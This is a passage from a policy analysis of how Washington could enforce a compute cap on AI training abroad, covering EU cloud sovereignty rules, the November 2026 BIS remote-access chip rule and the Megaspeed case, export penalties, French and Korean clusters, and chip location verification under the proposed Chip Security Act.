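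Level 3 requires European ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens. The Commission could make an exception for companies from a particular country, but only if that country had no measures that could force a cloud provider to disrupt its service. The United States has such measures in IEEPA and ECRA. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the country would also need to keep its market open to European cloud companies and have an EU decision recognizing its data protection. Washington could meet these last two conditions more easily than it could give up its sanctions powers.

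Level 4 allows no exceptions for foreign-owned providers, and no foreign company may effectively control the software's development or maintenance. Bleu and S3NS would probably fail because Microsoft and Google develop the software they use. The Commission expects about 1% of workloads to need this level, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so even a level 4 provider could fill its data center with Nvidia chips.

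A provider that violated the rules could face national fines, and its customers could sue for their losses. This would strengthen a hyperscaler's argument in an American court, since it could point to a specific European penalty for obeying American law. But a judge might answer that the company had chosen to sell a service it knew American law could interrupt.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in late November 2026. Parliament and the EU's national governments must both approve it, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) notes, and the Commission's budget plan has a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. Members of the European Parliament said in November that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). LeMagIT's *CADA Act*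 (2026) suggests that the draft's advantage for European providers might disappear from the final text.

Most of the opposition to the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act comes from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of a technology industry association. Some European critics think the proposal is too weak. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem and will probably preserve the status quo. That would help American enforcement, at least for a while, because the hyperscalers would keep most of their European customers.

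Even a strict version would not affect most commercial AI training. The levels apply to services for public bodies, so a private developer in Paris could still rent chips from Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Inside Global Tech notes that the Commission could later require companies in certain essential sectors, such as energy and health care, to assess their cloud providers in a similar way. Those companies are unlikely to train the largest models.

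Another part of the proposal, which could matter more for an AI limit, would have the EU and its members set aside computing time for "frontier AI priority projects", each involving at least three member states. If such a project broke the limit, Washington would be dealing with three or more allied governments that had supplied the compute themselves. That would be closer to the case of South Korea's Project 890 than to that of a private customer renting from Microsoft.

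The exception for legitimate foreign measures could help if the EU had signed the AI limit and put it into European law. An American order enforcing it might then count as legitimate, and a level 2 provider could obey the order without breaking the rule on foreign sanctions. As drafted, the exception doesn't cover the separate rule that no foreign government or company may be able to disrupt the service. A provider that had removed its remote controls to satisfy that rule would need its European staff, or a European regulator, to stop the run.

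## Southeast Asia: the November 2026 chip rule and the Megaspeed investigation

While a European cloud that met the EU's proposed higher levels would be largely out of Washington's reach, Washington has been extending its export controls in Southeast Asia. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whoever runs it. BIS also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

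The rule is probably the closest thing in American law to an AI limit that applies abroad, because it restricts what foreign data centers can do with chips they already have. BIS issued it during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's part in that case gives some idea of how firmly Washington enforces its rules when one of America's most valuable companies is involved.

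### A threshold of about 760 chips

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to get a license to ship chips that they know will go to a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The rule also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

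"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, Morrison Foerster explain. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data center can rent out about 760 H100s to Chinese companies before the rule applies. Newer chips are faster, so a few racks of Nvidia's GB300s would cross the threshold.

A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a leading model. At 40% of peak speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, though it could train GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, in about 12 days. BIS seems to have set the threshold low enough to cover almost any serious AI work, including running finished models for many users.

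The threshold is also easy for an operator to check because it depends on how many chips a customer can use. The operator doesn't have to measure how much computing the customer has done or estimate when a training run will pass a cap. An AI limit could also count chips, but it would then cover customers who rent thousands of them for weather forecasting or drug research and never train a large model.

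BIS counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from staying under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. That definition wouldn't obviously cover the facilities of three unrelated operators that each rent 700 chips to the same Chinese company, and none of the operators would necessarily know about the other rentals.

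Companies can't escape the rule by failing to ask questions. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. BIS has also dropped its usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a little American technology, so a server assembled in Taiwan is covered if it contains a single controlled chip.

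The new rule regulates the shipment of the chips instead of the rental service because in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its opinion that cloud services were outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS direct authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to a perceived gap in the agency's powers.

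BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could approve a Chinese customer it considers harmless.

### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

If a data center passes the threshold after receiving its chips, either the owner or the operator may have to apply for the license. Covering both is useful when a local company owns the building and another runs the servers.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS threatened only their future supplies, perhaps because these operators could argue they had relied on its advice about cloud computing. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

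BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, because recommendations are a large part of their business.

It also makes the operator's job harder. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so the operator would have to notice if a customer rented 10,000 of them for recommendations and later used them to train a language model. Patterns of activity might help, as Heim and colleagues argued, but a customer with a good reason to hide a training run could try to disguise it. Any AI limit with exemptions for particular uses would have the same problem.

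### American companies as the trusted channel

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might buy chips there and send them on to China.

Thailand is a U.S. treaty ally under the Manila Pact of 1954, which remained in force after SEATO, the organization it created, closed in 1977. Brazil is arguably an ally too, through the Rio Treaty of 1947. An alliance therefore does not guarantee easy access to chips. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add any other country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. In a dispute over an AI limit, the Commerce Secretary could use this power to add Britain without a new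 law.

American companies do not need the new license if someone files the required reports. The exemption covers chips for any company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Suppose a Malaysian company and a Malaysian subsidiary of Google each want 1,000 H100s for data centers in Johor. The Malaysian company has to apply to BIS and wait, and it may be refused, while Google's subsidiary can have its chips as soon as Nvidia can deliver them.

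A Malaysian developer in a hurry would then have a good reason to rent from Google. Over time, this should put more of the region's AI compute under the control of companies that Washington can give orders to. Local operators also gain a reason to look for an American parent company, as G42 has in Abu Dhabi.

The exemption treats a subsidiary as American because its owner is American. The Reagan administration did the same in 1982, and a Dutch court rejected the idea in the *Sensor* case. In 1982, American ownership subjected a subsidiary to an embargo. It now brings easier access to chips, so Google's Malaysian subsidiary is unlikely to go to court to prove that it is Malaysian. If Washington later used the same definition to give the subsidiary an order, the argument over its nationality could start again.

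American companies get no exemption from the first part of the rule. If Google wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to Alibaba, it needs a license. So BIS trusts American companies not to lose or resell their chips, but it doesn't let them decide how much computing power to sell to Chinese customers.

The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster adds that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. For a new data center, that would often be Nvidia or a server manufacturer, but the hyperscaler would report when it moved chips itself.

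To be useful, a report would have to show at least which company received chips, how many, and in which country. BIS could add these up to keep a running total of new American-owned compute in all five countries. It would get these figures much more often than under the Diffusion Rule, which required a count twice a year. But shipment reports are unlikely to show who rents the chips or what the renters are training. BIS would need the hyperscalers' customer records for that, and it has so far asked for reports mainly about deliveries. The reports also don't cover chips that arrived before November 2026.

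### What BIS threatened, and how Singapore and Malaysia responded

BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider restricting imports from them, requiring more licenses for advanced chips or lowering their status in the American export control system. It could put companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List, which names foreigners who need a license to receive American goods, or temporarily ban exports to them.

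Import restrictions would hurt businesses that have nothing to do with data centers. Malaysia and Thailand sell electronics and many other goods to the United States, so their governments have reason to have their own police and customs officers look for smuggled chips. BIS can do little of that work itself. The threat of restrictions resembles the pressure on South Korea in 1975, when Washington linked a reprocessing plant to financing for a separate reactor.

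The day after the announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singaporean officers had already joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the two countries intensified their investigations, and that prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the total would be more than 7,300 chips, nearly ten times the new threshold.

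Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth. Within two days of the announcement, the Malaysian government said data centers must comply with the rule.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar conditions on investors from China or anywhere else. Anwar said he had explained this to President Trump at a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila. He mentioned a $15 billion Google project and said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor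 and electronics industries.

It is not entirely clear what Anwar was agreeing to. He described a condition under which American companies could export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule mainly restricts chips going to Malaysia, so he may have been describing something else in the trade negotiations, or he may have misstated the rule.

Anwar compared the American condition to a Saudi oil investor wanting Malaysian oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing, and he said such conditions were a matter for private companies, not the government. That comes close to accepting nationality jurisdiction over American companies in Malaysia, which France refused to accept in the case of Dresser France in 1982.

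His position still conflicts with the rule in one respect. A Malaysian-owned data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs an American license, even though neither company is American. Malaysia would have to tolerate this or find another source of chips. The rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia or using Chinese chips there, so both governments have some room to avoid a confrontation.

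These responses are encouraging for Washington, but they are weak evidence of how the same governments would react to an AI limit. The rule targets Chinese customers and doesn't prevent the Malaysian government from training a model of any size, provided it can get a license for the chips. BIS isn't worried about a government project with no Chinese involvement. Malaysia loses some rental income if Alibaba leaves, but if Washington ordered Google to stop a national AI project in Johor, Anwar might find it harder to call this a private matter.

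### Where Megaspeed's chips went

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. If these GPUs had all been H100s in one cluster, they could have performed 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But Megaspeed had several kinds of chip and did business in at least four Southeast Asian countries.

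The central allegation is that some of the chips ended up in China. Megaspeed says it obeys all applicable laws, including American export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. As of early December, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

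If Megaspeed sent controlled chips to China without a license, it broke the law. Buying them on behalf of a Chinese company would also have been illegal, even if they stayed in Malaysia, because BIS already required a license for chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). But if Megaspeed owned the chips, kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it was probably using the gap that BIS closed only in November 2026.

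Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed show Nvidia hardware deals worth $13.3 billion and deposits of $3.6 billion from a unit of Alibaba (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*). The $13.3 billion far exceeds the value of the hardware that Megaspeed reportedly acquired, perhaps because it includes unfilled orders. The deposits suggest that Alibaba was a very important customer, but they are consistent with either a rental business or an illegal purchase. The records did not show that any hardware had reached China, according to a summary of press reports (Kagi News, 2026, *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe*).

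Evidence from Indonesia is harder to explain innocently, though it doesn't prove smuggling either. Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found empty server racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The chips may never have arrived, or Megaspeed may have put them somewhere else.

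On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed and related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. They now need a license for every item under American export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that diversion had occurred.

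The Entity List is not a criminal penalty, so BIS could act on a risk without proof. This makes the list a fairly quick tool, and it would also be fairly quick against a foreign company that seemed likely to break an AI limit. But BIS still took 17 months to use it after first inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025.

### Nvidia and the investigators

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published their account of the investigation on November 17. Commerce had opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

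By this account, Nvidia did what an American supplier should. It stopped selling to a suspicious customer within about a month of the request for records, before anyone had proved a violation.

But Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's 2025 ban, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about 23,000 chips at the average price implied by Megaspeed's earlier purchases. The records Reuters reviewed also include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers and distributors, so a customer it has banned can try to buy from one of them.

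If BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List in June 2025, the ban would have applied to every supplier, not just Nvidia. The later shipments might still have happened, but each company that knowingly supplied them would have broken the law.

The dispute over Nvidia's influence concerns emails that its general counsel, Tim Teter, sent to the Commerce investigators that August. Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the exchange, based on a New York Times report. The investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce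 to pause its work.

The evidence that Nvidia got the investigation stopped is weak, even though the order of events suggests it. Kessler's reply, as officials describe it, did not favor Nvidia. The case also became more serious when it moved to the Justice Department, which, unlike BIS, can bring criminal charges. Prosecutors sometimes ask an agency to hold back so that it doesn't alert a suspect or interfere with witnesses. That might also explain part of the delay in listing Megaspeed, though the company had known about the investigation since the inspection.

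Nvidia says that, as an American company, it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Kagi News reports that Nvidia has received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by the company or its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

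Huang resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The relationship brought the investigation to public attention and makes it harder to rely on Nvidia's judgment of Megaspeed as a customer, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed smuggled chips or that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

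BIS issued the remote access rule within days of the resignation and added Megaspeed to the Entity List a week later. The timing suggests that public pressure prompted these actions when the investigation alone had not, although officials must have been working on a rule of that length for some time. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

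Members of both parties want to know why Commerce took so long. Three Republican House committee chairs asked Huang for a closed briefing in early November, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department had let a company with ties to the administration interfere with enforcement. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened a separate inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

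The administration has not given a consistent explanation. Public Trust Tracker quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "Commerce has the pen", which put responsibility for a listing on Lutnick's department. President Trump defended Lutnick but said he "might have delayed it". *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told a hearing on December 3 that national security was "still being jeopardized".

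The Singaporean government also complains that it received "limited information or assistance" after asking the United States for help in September 2025. American agents had needed Singapore's officers to enter Megaspeed's premises, and later needed Indonesia's police to search the company's subsidiary there. Host states that get little help in return may be less willing to cooperate next time.

Megaspeed was a hard case partly because no American company ran its data centers. Nvidia could supply sales records and stop its own sales, but it couldn't see everything Megaspeed did with the chips. If Amazon or Microsoft had run the data centers, investigators could have asked it where the machines were and which customers were using them. But either company would have had at least as much access to senior officials as Nvidia had.

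### What American companies have paid for violations

The US government punishes American technology companies for breaking export rules. The table lists three of the largest cases of recent years. The amounts are rounded, and the last column gives the approximate time between the last illegal sale and the penalty.

| Company | Sales involved | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
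| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | 27% | 1.5 years |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 million of chip design tools to a Chinese military university | $140 million | 310% | 4 years |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker | $252 million | 200% | 3.5 years |

Seagate's case is the most relevant to data centers abroad because it involved the foreign direct product rule. Seagate made the drives outside the United States and argued that the rule didn't cover them. Its two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, and Seagate won the business they gave up. A hyperscaler could similarly read a new compute cap narrowly and take customers from more cautious rivals.

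Seagate also got the lightest penalty relative to its sales. BIS could have fined it up to about $2.2 billion but settled for $300 million, payable in installments over five years. BIS said the fine was more than double its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. It also suspended a ban on Seagate's exports, which would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms.

The two later penalties were harsher. Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had helped hide the university's identity. Applied Materials paid the maximum civil fine. It had sent the equipment to South Korea for assembly, and its Korean subsidiary then shipped it to China.

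Seagate's case also involved a foreign subsidiary, this one in Singapore. In all three cases, Washington recovered the money from an American company for business done partly through a subsidiary abroad. As far as is publicly known, neither Singapore nor South Korea tried to protect the local subsidiary as France protected Dresser's. They had less reason to, since the sales were over and no local jobs depended on completing them.

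The penalties were small compared with the companies' sales. Applied Materials has annual revenue of about $28 billion, so its fine equaled about three days of sales. Cadence's penalty equaled about eleven days and Seagate's about fifteen. None of the three lost its right to export.

The Justice and Commerce Departments say enforcement has become much tougher. In a joint statement, they cite 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations and an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. The penalty increase is hard to reconcile with the table. Seagate's penalty dates from the Biden years, so eighteen times the Biden total would be at least $5.4 billion. The departments may have been comparing averages or shorter periods, but they did not explain the calculation.

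Fines come long after a violation, so their main use would be to deter a hyperscaler from ignoring an order, but the size of the possible fine is uncertain. Renting 50,000 H100s for 58 days at $2 per chip per hour costs about $139 million, so a maximum fine of twice the rental's value would be about $278 million. If BIS instead used twice the value of the chips, at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $3 billion. A large hyperscaler could afford the smaller fine fairly easily, and might pay it to keep an important customer or avoid a fight with the host state.

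## Allied data centers with no American operator: France and South Korea

A fine can deter an American operator, but in France and South Korea, local companies buy Nvidia's chips and run some of the largest clusters themselves. Both countries are treaty allies, and their companies ordinarily need no license from BIS to buy advanced chips. Washington therefore has no American operator to give orders to at these clusters and no license conditions to enforce.

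### Mistral and the French campuses

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, has made two large purchases of Nvidia hardware. By mid-2026 it was running 18,000 GB200 systems, according to Nvidia, and was building a 44-megawatt data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, to hold 13,800 of the newer GB300s. BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026) reports that the French company Eclairion owns and runs the building. Mistral's main investor is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, according to Techzine.

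Seven banks, none of them American, lent Mistral about $830 million for the GB300s, or roughly $60,000 per chip including installation and operation. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls the loan "limited recourse", meaning they must rely mainly on the project for repayment. About $720 million of the loan is in dollars. Dollar payments usually pass through American banks, so sanctions could disrupt the repayments, but the chips would keep running.

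Mistral will make computing capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel available to an American customer, Nvidia, according to Mistral's lawyers, Gide. Nvidia also owns a small stake in Mistral. It could stop its own jobs as a customer and complain as a minority shareholder, but neither role would let it stop Mistral's training runs.

The biggest French project has a more prominent American partner in Nvidia, which in May 2025 announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris, with Mistral, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati investor MGX. The first phase is due in 2028. For enforcement, the operator of each hall will matter more than the founding partners. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) expects France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

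### South Korea's 260,000 chips

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and several companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs.

| Buyer | Approximate number of GPUs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Government, with the cloud companies NHN, Kakao and Naver | 50,000 | A national computing center and Korean clouds |
| Samsung | 50,000 | Designing and making chips and other products |
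| SK Group | 50,000 | Its own subsidiaries and outside customers |
| Hyundai | 50,000 | Self-driving cars and factories |
| Naver | 60,000 | Its own models and cloud |

Nvidia did not disclose the price. TechRepublic's *Nvidia to Supply South Korea With Over 260,000 AI Chips* (2025) puts the whole effort at about $10 billion, and CRN Asia's *Why is Nvidia betting big on South Korea with 260,000 GPU deployments* puts Hyundai's part at about $3 billion. The government separately bought 13,000 GPUs with an extra budget of 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion. The first of those arrived by December 1, 2025, according to Asia Business Daily.

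Some Korean projects do have American partners. Amazon and SK are building a data center of about 100 megawatts at Ulsan, and OpenAI has agreed with Samsung and SK to plan others. Washington could give Amazon orders about the machines Amazon runs at Ulsan, but Samsung's and Hyundai's clusters have no American operator to receive such orders.

Most of this compute was still only planned in mid-2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster of AI chips operating in South Korea. Refusing new chips would therefore hurt South Korea more than Mistral, which already has thousands of chips running.

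### Why a chip ban would not stop a training run

Suppose that France has signed an AI limit of 10^26 operations per training run, and that Mistral is about to exceed it with French government support. At 40% of peak speed, 13,800 GB300s need this long to reach the cap:

10^26 ÷ (13,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

Washington learns of the run on day 63, with three weeks left. BIS could tell Nvidia that afternoon to stop all shipments to Mistral, but the run would continue because the electricity, staff, data and installed chips it needs are all in France. Unlike the Tarapur reactors, it needs no regular deliveries from abroad.

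A chip ban would do more damage to Mistral's plans. The company wants 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. At the 3.2 kilowatts per chip implied by the new site, that is about 63,000 chips, and its two purchases so far come to about half that. Mistral would fall behind competitors that could still buy chips. But a cap of 10^26 operations doesn't rise as chips improve, so Mistral could still exceed it about four times a year with the chips it already has.

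License conditions would have to be in place before the chips arrived, as they were for G42 and Humain. Mistral and the Korean buyers accepted no such conditions. According to 3DTested, the Trump administration considered in March 2026 requiring approval for orders of more than 1,000 chips, even from allies. That requirement would have covered Mistral's purchase and each of the large Korean ones, but BIS's November rule imposed no general license requirement on France or South Korea.

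BIS could still write a cap on the use of chips already delivered, as in the British example. That would also make it easier to cut off support. American export rules already forbid anyone to finance, service or use a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Once a run above the cap counted as a violation, Nvidia, Eclairion and the banks would risk American penalties for supporting the run. The French government could respond by ordering Eclairion to keep the power on.

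### Cutting off software and repairs

The software on the cluster would keep working without new support from Nvidia, because Nvidia's drivers and CUDA, the software that lets programs use its chips, don't need regular permission from the company to run. Mistral would stop getting security fixes and improvements, which would matter more with each new model it built. It would also lose help from Nvidia's engineers, a bigger problem in the first weeks of a new data center than near the end of a training run.

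A modest stock of spare GPUs would cover Mistral's repairs for years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, Mistral would need about 62 replacements a year, or three or four in the last three weeks of the run.

Those chips were older, and training strains chips heavily, so the true rate could be much higher. The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run give a rough upper bound. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, Mistral would lose about 1% of its chips in three weeks at the same rate, and 4% over an 84-day run. Losing 4% would delay the run by perhaps two days. A broken cooling pump or network switch could idle many chips at once, but other companies also sell pumps and some kinds of switches.

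| American measure | How soon it could take effect | Effect on a run with three weeks left | Effect after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | The same day | None | Mistral can't expand or replace aging chips |
| Attach conditions to future licenses | At the next order | None, unless Mistral stops to protect that order | Depends on how much Mistral still wants to buy |
| End software updates and support | The same day | Little | Security holes and trouble running new software |
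| End repairs and spare parts | The same day | Very little | A slowly shrinking cluster |

All four measures might work as threats, but the decision whether to comply would still be made in Paris. Mistral could decide that one model wasn't worth losing 30,000 future chips, and its banks would probably agree.

Nvidia could stop the run directly only if the chips had a remote off switch, and the company says they don't.

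### How a chip can report its location

Congress and Nvidia have been working on a different kind of control, software that shows where a chip is. Its main purpose is to catch smugglers.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip uses its key to produce a reply that no other chip could give, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

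maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip's reply reaches a landmark in Paris after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, because a round trip from there would take at least 95 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since network traffic could have delayed a reply from a chip in the next building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several landmarks give a better estimate. Even then, the estimate can identify a country or region but not a building, and it can be uncertain near a border.

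These location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also say a smuggler could cheat by using fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or by taking over a landmark. The checks also don't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

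Physical inspections also have problems. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid smuggling to China by showing inspectors fake servers with real-looking labels and serial numbers.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that estimates where chips are from network delays and other data. On November 30, 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Mistral might count as a neocloud because it rents out computing power. Samsung and Hyundai are buying chips mainly for their own use, so they probably would not.

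### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The requirement makes no exception for allies. Commerce could choose location checks based on network delay, on-site audits, or something else. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler would have time to prepare.

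An earlier version of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let a company headquartered in the United States certify that it still controlled its own chips. Microsoft could have done this for a data center near Paris, but Mistral, a French company, could not have.

The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July report posted by Senator Jim Banks' office, said that the Senate's main package of amendments would include it. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Rehman wrote in November that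 negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its worry has some basis, because any system that lets outsiders query a chip gives hackers something to attack, and foreign customers may suspect that the system does more than its makers admit. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. A French or Korean buyer that wants independence from Washington might have similar suspicions.

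Supporters reply that the bill rules out the features Nvidia fears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group also argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. The clause is a good answer to Nvidia, but it also means the act would give Washington no new way to stop a training run in an allied country.

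The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks weaker now. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that Nvidia's engineers and other representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, but less than three weeks later it required many foreign customers to use its own tool.

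### Location and use

A location check would have found nothing wrong with the French training run, because Mistral's chips would have been in Bruyères-le-Châtel, where Mistral said it would put them. A chip replies to a landmark server in the same way whether it is idle, forecasting the weather or training a model above the cap.

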